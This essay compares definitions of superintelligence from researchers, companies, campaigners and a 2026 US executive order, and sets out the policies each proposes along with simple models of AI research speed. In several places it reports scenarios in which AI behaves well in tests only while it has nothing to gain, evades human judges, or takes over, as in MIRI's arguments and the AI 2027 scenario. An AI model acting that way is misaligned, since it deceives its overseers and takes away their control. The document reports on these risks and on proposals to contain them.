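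A mathematical definition, the Legg–Hutter score, underlies these informal ones. It measures an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate. If *V* is the total reward the agent can expect on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, the score is the sum of 2^(−*K*) × *V* over all such tasks. Simpler tasks therefore count for more, and a task whose description is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Genewein and colleagues use the score to argue that intelligence extends along a continuum far above the human level. The score can't show where on that continuum ASI begins, but they say their argument doesn't need an exact threshold.

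### Three hundred thousand person-years

Suppose DeepMind's comparison group has 30,000 experts, who put in 300,000 person-years of work over ten years. At the low end of Amodei's range, a million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a single year, or 33 times as much. If the work could be divided without limit, they would finish the experts' ten years of work in about 11 days.

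Amodei's country has far more copies than it needs to pass this test by volume of work. At ten times human speed, 30,000 copies would do in one year what 30,000 experts do in ten. Even a chain of reasoning that took the experts the whole decade, because each step depended on the one before, would take the copies only a year if the time was spent on thinking and not on experiments.

A developer could reach that number without making any copy more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, which gives a little over 11. At tenfold growth, a company that could run 1,000 expert-level copies at the required speed could run 30,000 about 18 months later.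 If the only change were a fourfold yearly improvement in costs, which they consider a conservative estimate, reaching 30,000 would take about two and a half years.

One copy alone falls between AGI and ASI, but 30,000 copies together might pass the test for ASI. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would not amount to the step from AGI to ASI. On that view, a company might acquire a superintelligence by buying more chips. People who read about it in the news and pictured a mind that thinks thoughts no human could would badly misunderstand what the company had built.

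### Problems that need one better idea

DeepMind's definition requires a system to complete the experts' work sooner and also to do it better, which are separate achievements. Extra labour improves the result when a problem splits into many parts, as when researchers screen a million chemicals for a useful drug. It may help little when a problem depends on somebody finding the right idea.

Suppose each year of expert thought independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the idea. The 30,000 experts would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding it in their decade. The country of geniuses would complete ten million person-years of thought in one year, and would almost certainly find it in that time. Under these assumptions, a large number of thinkers is a good substitute for brilliance, provided that somebody can recognise the right idea among the wrong ones.

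If instead no mind of that kind would ever have the idea, the chance of success is zero however many years of thought the country supplies. The copies' shared blind spots cause a milder form of this problem. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the model's way of thinking rules the idea out, the country's chance of success can't exceed 50 per cent.

Genewein and colleagues are similarly cautious about what groups of AI systems can do. They attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to members working in parallel and bringing different specialities. Copying a model plainly allows parallel work, but they say it is an open research question whether copies with different instructions would provide enough specialisation. They expect large groups of human-level systems to become superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", but don't know whether this would extend to most research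 or only to tasks that groups can easily share out.

To describe what might be missing, Genewein and colleagues borrow a scheme from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules or concepts, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did in 2016 with a move that astonished expert commentators. Transformative creativity produces a new set of concepts, as the founders of quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues suggest that most of AI's achievements so far, including new theorems and protein structures, belong to the first two kinds, and that the third may be the distinguishing requirement of ASI. One obstacle they discuss is that a model trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones.

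They quote a test of this ability proposed by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. The test is to give an AI system the information that Albert Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. The comparison is again with one person, and the number of copies doesn't matter unless at least one of them can make the discovery.

General relativity may also be a slightly misleading example, because a human did discover it. A country whose citizens are all smarter than Nobel laureates would presumably include some who could do the same, and could give each of them centuries of subjective time. The country therefore probably passes DeepMind's test on quality as well as volume for discoveries within the range of the best human minds. It's unclear whether it could solve problems that a human Einstein would have failed to solve, but DeepMind's definition doesn't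 require this, since an ASI only has to beat the human group.

### Recognising superintelligence

We might not recognise an ASI if we had one, because mundane tasks wouldn't distinguish it from weaker systems, as Genewein and colleagues point out. They concede that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". An actual contest on just one problem would occupy tens of thousands of people for a decade. Paying 30,000 experts $100,000 a year for that long would cost $30 billion, and the definition covers virtually all domains. The organisers would also have to keep the experts from using anything invented after 2010.

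It would be easier to compare an AI's work with what many fields achieved between 2010 and 2020. But an AI trained on later documents would already have seen the answers. Hassabis's test has the same problem. It would need a model whose training data contained no twentieth-century physics, and there is far less text from before 1905 than developers use to train a modern model.

Scores that don't depend on human performance could avoid this problem. Chess programs far surpass every human player, and their developers still measure progress by having them play one another. Genewein and colleagues suggest extending that method to other contests between AI systems, having AI design tests that separate strong systems from weaker ones, or measuring indirect effects such as economic productivity. These methods could show that one system is better than another, but nobody yet knows how to turn such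 results into a measure of general ability above the human level.

More modest definitions are easier to test. Mustafa Suleyman, who later became head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" for what he called artificial capable intelligence, in which an AI starts with $100,000 and must make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked that the test uses a complex real-world task, but objected that it covers only a narrow kind of ability and that aiming an AI purely at profit might encourage unwanted behavior. Passing it would also fall well short of showing superintelligence, since some people can do the same.

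Alongside its definition, DeepMind's report proposes a research agenda rather than a transition plan. The agenda includes better forecasts, benchmarks that still work above the human level, studies of how groups of AI systems improve with size, and research into how a deliberate slowdown could work, for example through taxes or prohibitions. To concentrate on how the technology might develop, Genewein and colleagues assume that researchers will solve alignment to a sufficient degree, but they stress that this is a working assumption they do not make lightly.

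They think there may not be much time for this research. With low confidence, they expect that AI progress is more likely to stall before AGI, or to continue fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, than to stop exactly at the human level. They find it hard to dismiss the possibility of ASI within a decade or two. If the transition is smooth, there may be no obvious moment to announce that AI has reached AGI and that preparations for ASI should begin.

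### OpenAI: "dramatically more capable than even AGI"

Three years earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had discussed preparations of this kind in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where they described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The Decoder noted at the time, in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, that they did not specify the term further.

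The forecast is more informative than the definition because it compares skill with an expert's and output with a corporation's. If the forecast describes superintelligence, Amodei's country would easily qualify, at least for work done through a computer. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, several times the staff of the world's largest private employers. The definition, "dramatically more capable than even AGI", seems to set a higher bar, but how much higher depends on what counts as AGI.

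OpenAI and DeepMind set different thresholds for AGI. OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this definition to their fourth level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. DeepMind's 2026 report puts AGI at the second level, the 50th percentile. An autonomous system at the 90th percentile would therefore be past DeepMind's threshold but short of OpenAI's. Employees of the two companies may mean different periods when they talk about what comes "after AGI".

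Like Amodei's definition, the charter's includes autonomy. Neither DeepMind paper requires it. Genewein and colleagues think a system that only answers questions could in principle be superintelligent, although they expect commercial pressure to push developers towards agents that act independently.

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. The second option resembles the pacing that Amodei called for in 2026. They also expected the world to need an authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits, and restrict how companies deploy their systems. Finally, they called for research into how to make a superintelligence safe, a problem they acknowledged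 was unsolved.

The authority would oversee only projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. OpenAI gave no number for the threshold. If it were based on computing power, inspectors could check it by counting chips and measuring electricity, without having to agree on what superintelligence is.

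But an agency would have to revise such a threshold often. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, as DeepMind's estimate implies, after four years a developer could build an equally capable system with about one eightieth of the original amount. If the agency left the threshold unchanged, more and more of the systems it was set up to inspect would fall below it.

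Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also said that OpenAI was building the technology because they expected great benefits and thought that stopping its development would be difficult and risky. It was getting cheaper to build and more developers were working on it, so they argued that a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. They wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits for the most powerful systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this.

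### OpenAI's plan for alignment

Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to carry out the technical part. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote of "AI systems much smarter than us" and said in a footnote that they chose the term superintelligence over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". They were unsure how quickly AI would develop, so they aimed at the harder target. That is a reasonable use of a vague term, since a method that could align a mind far above the human level would probably work on weaker ones too. But they set no threshold, so it was unclear exactly which systems a finished solution was supposed to cover.

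The level of capability mattered because the usual training methods rely on people to judge whether an AI's behaviour is good. Leike and Sutskever expected those methods to fail once the AI was much smarter than its judges. They proposed building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, running it on vast amounts of computing power, and using it to align stronger systems step by step, up to ones far more capable than itself.

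The first automated researcher would have to be trustworthy. The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone, and to automate the search for harmful behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods detected them.

Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the problem, and in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. They defined success more precisely than they defined superintelligence. Success had to include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities, with evidence, that they had solved the problem. If they couldn't reach high confidence in a solution, they hoped their findings would at least help others plan.

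OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that allocation. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

The promise was also smaller than a permanent fifth of OpenAI's computing power, because it covered only what the company had already secured. DeepMind estimates that better hardware and rising investment together multiply the industry's computing power by about 3.75 each year. If OpenAI's had grown at that rate, a fifth of its mid-2023 total would have been about 5 per cent of its total a year later, and less than 0.5 per cent by mid-2026, a year before the team's deadline.

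## What do risk researchers, campaigners and governments mean by superintelligence, and what do they propose?

People who want governments to stop or restrain the AI companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything, a more capable system than Amodei's country of geniuses. Many of them want to prohibit it. But since September 2026, the United States government's official definition of "Super Intelligence" has covered almost every kind of AI, apparently including programs that recommend films.

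### Ten thousand times human speed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the alignment of very capable AI for two decades. Its essay *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Amodei required superiority only in most relevant fields, and his examples don't include war.

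MIRI asks readers to imagine superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Amodei uses a similar image, but the copies in his country work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In one week, each of MIRI's scientists would do about 200 years of thinking, and each of Amodei's geniuses between ten weeks and two years. MIRI calls its nation a minimum because computers could run even faster, and because digital minds could probably think and share information in better ways than humans can, which would give them an advantage in quality as well as speed.

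The difference in speed may matter less than it appears. MIRI admits that faster thinking doesn't shorten research proportionally, because tests take time, just as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. Suppose a project takes human scientists nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. The thinking would take 33 days at 100 times human speed and eight hours at 10,000 times, but the experiments would still take a year. MIRI argues that a very fast thinker would need fewer tests because it would plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. It might also use tiny machines or engineered microbes to run experiments sooner. If these methods cut the year to a week, the faster mind would finish in just over a week and the slower one in about 40 days.

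In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares describe intelligence as the ability to predict events and steer them towards a chosen outcome. They describe a superintelligence as a mind better than humans at nearly every kind of prediction and steering. This definition is based on results, so the advantage could come from speed, numbers or quality. A country of geniuses that consistently out-planned human governments would seem to qualify, if the whole country counts as a single mind.

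MIRI's essay is less precise about the level of AI when it makes forecasts. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops "smarter-than-human AI" this decade, a phrase that also covers a mind slightly better than the best human. Elsewhere the essay uses that phrase interchangeably with "superintelligence". This matters little if AI passes quickly through the human range, as MIRI expects. But if that stage could last for years, it is unclear which system the forecast is about.

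### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI proposes an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over the hardware and other resources developers need. It considers rules in the United States and a few allied countries insufficient because it believes a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively soon, though this is their judgement and they give no calculation for it.

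The case for a ban instead of a research programme depends on how capable the AI is. Developers now correct a model's faults by trying many approaches and learning from the failures, which works only while people survive the failures. MIRI, like Leike and Sutskever, expects training that relies on human judges to fail once the AI is much smarter than the judges. It adds that some faults may not appear until an AI has a real chance of taking over. An AI that behaved well in a test might have done so because it had nothing to gain from behaving badly.

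OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped to use a roughly human-level AI to align stronger ones. MIRI thinks this is unsound because people would be relying on an AI they hadn't yet aligned to do very complex work. It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme of human researchers would succeed, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and many other people have reasons to exaggerate their favourite ideas. It thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers, whereas Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, so their plans involve vastly different delays.

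MIRI's first request to governments is smaller than a ban. It wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects if they decide to. Governments would have to:

- identify the companies and other groups involved
- track the specialised hardware
- confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored, secure sites
- agree beforehand who can order a shutdown and how people will carry it out.

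MIRI hopes that people who reject a ban will still support the switch, because it would also help with smaller accidents. One of its examples is a group of AI systems that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet with messages to one another.

Officials could use the switch without deciding whether any system was superintelligent. MIRI considers this important because nobody can predict when AI will become superintelligent, and it thinks waiting to find out would probably be fatal. Development would therefore have to stop well short of superintelligence, quite possibly before anyone had built a "country of geniuses".

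### A prohibition in one sentence, and in a bill

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls in a single sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its short introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. MIRI also makes scientific consensus a condition for building superintelligence, but the Statement would keep the prohibition in place without strong public support, even if scientists agreed that development was safe.

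In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes the bill's three measures. The new department would write safety rules and review models. Until the review process was working, the bill would pause the development of any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Superintelligence would be illegal until Congress passed another law to permit it. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

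The pause limits computing operations, which a developer can count, so it doesn't depend on what superintelligence means. It would almost certainly cover the training of a country of geniuses, at least until better algorithms made it possible to train such a system with far fewer operations. The ban needs a definition clear enough for a court to imprison somebody for breaking it. A regulator would also have to apply that definition before the system was finished, because the ban is meant to prevent any such system from ever existing.

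Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for all three measures, but Landes notes that the bills remain in committee. American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. According to Landes, these voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The elections therefore don't show that the public supports a ban, since people with those worries may have no opinion about superintelligence.

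### Deterrence and the arms race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They doubt that states will simply agree to hold back from building it. Because the first state to control it might dominate every other, they expect rivals to sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding, with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on its data centres. Every state could foresee this, so none would have much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would combine it with measures to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and with investment in each country's own strength, such as its ability to make chips.

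Their definition describes what a state might win, but the sabotage has to happen earlier. A government that waited until its rival's AI was vastly better than humans would probably be too late. It would have to act when the rival's project was at the level of a country of geniuses, or earlier.

It would also have to judge the rival's progress correctly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise. Two governments might look at the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead. If sabotage were the agreed response, a government could attack a project that posed no threat or ignore one that did.

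Rendall and colleagues expect AGI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, so their AGI is close to Amodei's powerful AI. Their superintelligence is far beyond that, "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". Bostrom illustrated the gap with more intelligent animals (chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants), so theirs is one of the highest standards proposed.

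Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China, and only the first, the loss of human control over the future, requires a mind so far above ours. The second is that a country could start a race and lose it, which might happen at any level of AI. The third is that the race could cause a war. Governments might let AI take part in decisions about nuclear weapons to respond faster. They might also fear that a rival's AI would soon be able to find and destroy their missile submarines in a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. But a mistaken fear could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

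They advise the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that China doesn't yet seem determined to run. A 2024 report by a commission that advises Congress instead recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Since two of the three dangers don't depend on superintelligence, the case against racing would also apply to a country of geniuses.

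### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Most of these definitions leave out the stages leading to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe four stages in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. A superhuman coder can do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all the mental work of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at that work than any human. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

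The superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher are genius-level AI within one field, since their advantage comes mainly from their speed and numbers. In the later stages, the AI also thinks better than any human. No stage quite matches Amodei's country, whose geniuses would be as impressive in biology or fiction as in programming. In the scenario, AI first becomes extraordinarily good at improving AI, then uses that skill to become as good at everything else. If development went this way, a government that waited to apply its safeguards until AI surpassed Nobel laureates in most fields could find that the company already had superintelligent AI researchers.

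Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario as a forecast with two endings. In one, the developers keep racing and AI takes over the world. In the other, they slow down and keep control. The second ending is not a plan, and Kokotajlo and colleagues said they did not recommend it, because it relies on a good deal of luck.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue it is a mistake to plan around levels of intelligence. They focus more on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have about the same brains as people in the Stone Age but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that people will use to increase their own abilities.

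DeepMind's researchers limited the human experts in their comparison to the technology of 2010, which kept out AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the comparison should be with people who use AI, since those are the people any dangerous system would face.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, because an AI system can do little unless people give it access to other systems, money or the authority to act. People can limit all of these. Companies can audit and monitor their AI, restrict what it can reach and add mechanisms that stop it when something goes wrong. They want public policy to aim for resilience, so that society can withstand and recover from failures that nobody predicted. They oppose plans to keep advanced AI in a few trusted hands, partly because such plans concentrate power and would fail as soon as the technology spread.

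Resilience would help against a country of geniuses. Better cyber defences, for example, reduce the damage whether the attacker is a criminal using AI or the AI itself. But Amodei's definition includes much of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to withhold, such as access to the internet and to laboratory equipment. They therefore disagree partly about what companies will choose to connect to their models, which no one can predict from a definition of intelligence.

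### The official meaning of "Super Intelligence"

In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump urged the United States to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with a term that already had a technical meaning.

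A week later, the White House made the change policy with *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and other documents, as far as the law allows. The full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, justifies the change by claiming that the technology now far exceeds what people imagined when the field got its name 70 years ago. That is doubtful, because I. J. Good described a machine that far surpassed any human only nine years after the field was named. Hindustan Times gives another reason for the change, that AI has become unpopular, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

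The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't require any unusual intelligence. The statute, as given in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films seems to qualify, as does a chess program, which Bostrom's definition excludes.

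This definition may be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress that reflects the abilities of the most advanced systems. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public and that only Congress can change the statute. If Congress adopted a new definition, it might change which products existing AI laws cover. The order itself places no duties on private companies and sets no penalties.

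Trump's own statements go further. According to Arnold & Porter, he posted in October that the White House considers people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY". On the day of the November deadline, he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). Federal officials who follow the order have no separate word for the kind of AI that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

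Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with executives from six companies. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, in Hindustan Times, lists the executives. Amodei signed for Anthropic, although he had called the word "superintelligence" meaningless. Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 proposal for governing superintelligence, signed for OpenAI.

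The one-page accord commits each company to four kinds of oversight:

- internal controls on its models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

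According to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), every company "training and deploying frontier models" should have these controls. The commitments therefore apply whether or not a model is superintelligent, so they would cover a country of geniuses as well as today's models.

They would not require a company to stop at that level or any other. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no standard way of testing models. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force will report on the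 risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, while China's statement called it the China–US AI Dialogue. The two names mean the same thing under the definition of superintelligence that Washington adopted four days after its announcement. Researchers use the word for systems that nobody has built yet, so by their definitions a superintelligence dialogue would exclude the existing systems that an AI dialogue would cover.

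### The definitions side by side

The last column of this table asks whether each proposal would apply to Amodei's country as he literally defines it.

| Source and term | Compared with | Breadth | Source of the advantage | Proposal | Applies to the country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | Quality, with no upper limit | Build one early, if people can keep it docile | Unclear, as its lead over people may be too small |
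| Vinge, weak and strong superhumanity | A human mind | A whole mind | Speed if weak, more than speed if strong | None, but he warned that confinement would fail | Yes, the warning covers both kinds |
| Bostrom, superintelligence | The best human minds | Many very general domains | Speed, number or quality | Have safeguards ready before it exists | Yes, if the copies count as a collective |
| Amodei, powerful AI | A Nobel laureate | Most relevant fields | Mainly speed and number | Outside evaluators, speed limits, laws and treaties | Yes |
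| Morris and colleagues, ASI | Every individual | Most cognitive tasks | Quality | Match a system's independence to its risks | Yes, as to all AI |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks | Speed, number and quality | A research agenda | Probably |
| OpenAI, superintelligence | AGI | Not stated | Not stated | An inspecting authority and automated alignment research | Yes, above the authority's threshold |
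| MIRI, ASI | Humans, or at least a nation of scientists at 10,000 times human speed | All capacities | Speed, and probably quality | An off switch and a worldwide ban | The switch would; the ban would in practice |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, superintelligence | Humans | Nearly all prediction and steering | Any | A worldwide halt | Yes, in practice |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not stated | Prohibition until there is consensus and public support | Disputable |
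| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, superintelligence | Humans | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Not stated | Deterrence by sabotage, controls on chips, national strength | Yes, if rivals see a bid for dominance |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, ASI | The best human | Every cognitive task | Quality, after stages that rely on speed and number | None, as it is a forecast | Not applicable |
| Rendall and colleagues, ASI | Humans, as humans compare with frogs | Not stated | Quality | Safety work and cooperation instead of a race | Yes |
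| Narayanan and Kapoor, no threshold | People who use AI | Not applicable | Power, not intelligence | Resilience | Yes |
| The White House, "Super Intelligence" | Nobody | Any predictions, recommendations or decisions | None needed | A new name for AI | Yes, as to nearly all AI |

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the hardest case because it proposes a ban, so its definition decides what is illegal. A regulator might test one copy of a model against the best living specialist in each field. Under Amodei's definition, that copy need only be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so it could fail to "significantly outperform all humans", and the company could lawfully run a million copies. A regulator who tested the million copies together would find that they did more and better work than any person, and would shut them down. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would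 raise the same dispute unless its definition specified whether copies count separately.

A limit on computing power avoids that argument but covers systems that nobody considers superintelligent. A pause at 10^25 operations would delay a large model for medical research as well as a general agent that could run a company. It would also miss a country of geniuses built from many copies of a model trained just below the limit, because the limit applies to training, not to how many copies a company runs afterwards.

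## How much more could minds far beyond human genius achieve?

If a far-superhuman AI could do little more than a country of geniuses, one plan might work for both. In that case, the slow experiments and missing data that limit the geniuses would also limit the more intelligent AI. But if intelligence keeps producing large gains well above the human level, a plan for the country of geniuses may be useless for the far-superhuman AI. Dario Amodei leans towards the first view, and many of his critics hold the second.

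### What intelligence can't replace

Amodei takes his argument from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves very little once it has run out of planes. He thinks people should similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this benefit the marginal return to intelligence.

He uses the idea to reject two extreme forecasts. In one, powerful AI solves every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. In the other, it adds almost nothing, because data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress. He expects the truth to lie between them and to vary by task, depending on five limiting factors, some of which are rigid at first but weaken over time.

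| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What intelligence might do about it in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, so experiments on them take time | Invent laboratory methods that make live animals unnecessary |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator |
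| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict very far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity | He suggests nothing |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts | Improve the system of clinical trials, or help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

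The three-body example is a case of chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A further thousandfold improvement would add another ten days. A far better mind would have almost no advantage at this kind of prediction, although it might find a way to influence the system and so not need a long forecast.

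Human constraints are different, because people could remove them if they chose to. Arena Magazine's *life liberty and superintelligence* gives American health care and defence procurement as examples. For decades, people have had creative ideas for improving both but have lacked the political will to carry them out. Even if an AI had better ideas, the same lack of will might block them.

Amodei expects the other factors to restrict intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around them gradually. In a footnote, he applies this to AI smarter than his country of geniuses. He writes that people will probably use powerful AI to build still more powerful AI, and that it will keep getting smarter quickly. But he expects this to matter less than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it can do.

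He was blunter in a later interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, where he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems such as those in biology. A million copies running at 100 times human speed, the top of his range, would do as much thinking as 100 million geniuses. He granted that chess and Go reward intelligence far above the human level, but said the real world has many more obstacles, since at some point you have to try things out, and you have to comply with the law or get it changed.

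The footnote concerns only the speed of scientific progress "outside AI". Experiments in AI research run mostly on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow, so returns to intelligence may stay high there for longer. But Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that digital researchers would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and that they could not speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit.

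### Thinking time and experiment time

A simple model captures MIRI's point that faster thinking doesn't shorten research in proportion. Suppose a project needs *E* years of experiments, each of which depends on the one before, and *W* years of thinking at human speed. A mind that thinks *s* times as fast as a human will finish in

*T* = *E* + *W*/*s* years.

A project that requires four years of experiments and six years of thinking would take human researchers ten years. Thinking ten times faster would cut this to 4.6 years, and thinking a hundred times faster would cut it to 4.06. Even an infinitely fast mind would need four years for the experiments, so nearly all the benefit of thinking faster comes from the first tenfold speed-up.

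A better mind might also need fewer experiments. If it needs only a fraction *q* of them, the time becomes *qE* + *W*/*s*. The table gives this time in years at both ends of Amodei's range of speeds and at 10,000 times human speed, the figure MIRI uses.

| Share of experiments still needed | 10 times human speed | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.60 | 4.06 | 4.00 |
| Half | 2.60 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
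| One tenth | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

For a mind already working at tenfold speed, halving the experiments saves two years, while thinking ten times faster again saves only about six and a half months. Avoiding 13.5 per cent of the experiments would save as much time as the extra speed. The dispute over far-superhuman AI, at least in science, is therefore largely about *q*.

Genius-level AI would also reduce *q*, because its copies would have time to plan each experiment carefully, as MIRI expects of fast minds. Suppose copies running at 100 times human speed did 60 years' worth of thinking on this project instead of six, and the extra thought let them skip half the experiments. They would finish in 2.6 years, well ahead of copies that did only six years' worth of thinking. A far-superhuman mind that skipped the same experiments could save at most another 0.6 years, however fast it thought.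 To do much better, it would have to find a way to avoid experiments that the geniuses still thought necessary after 60 years' worth of thinking.

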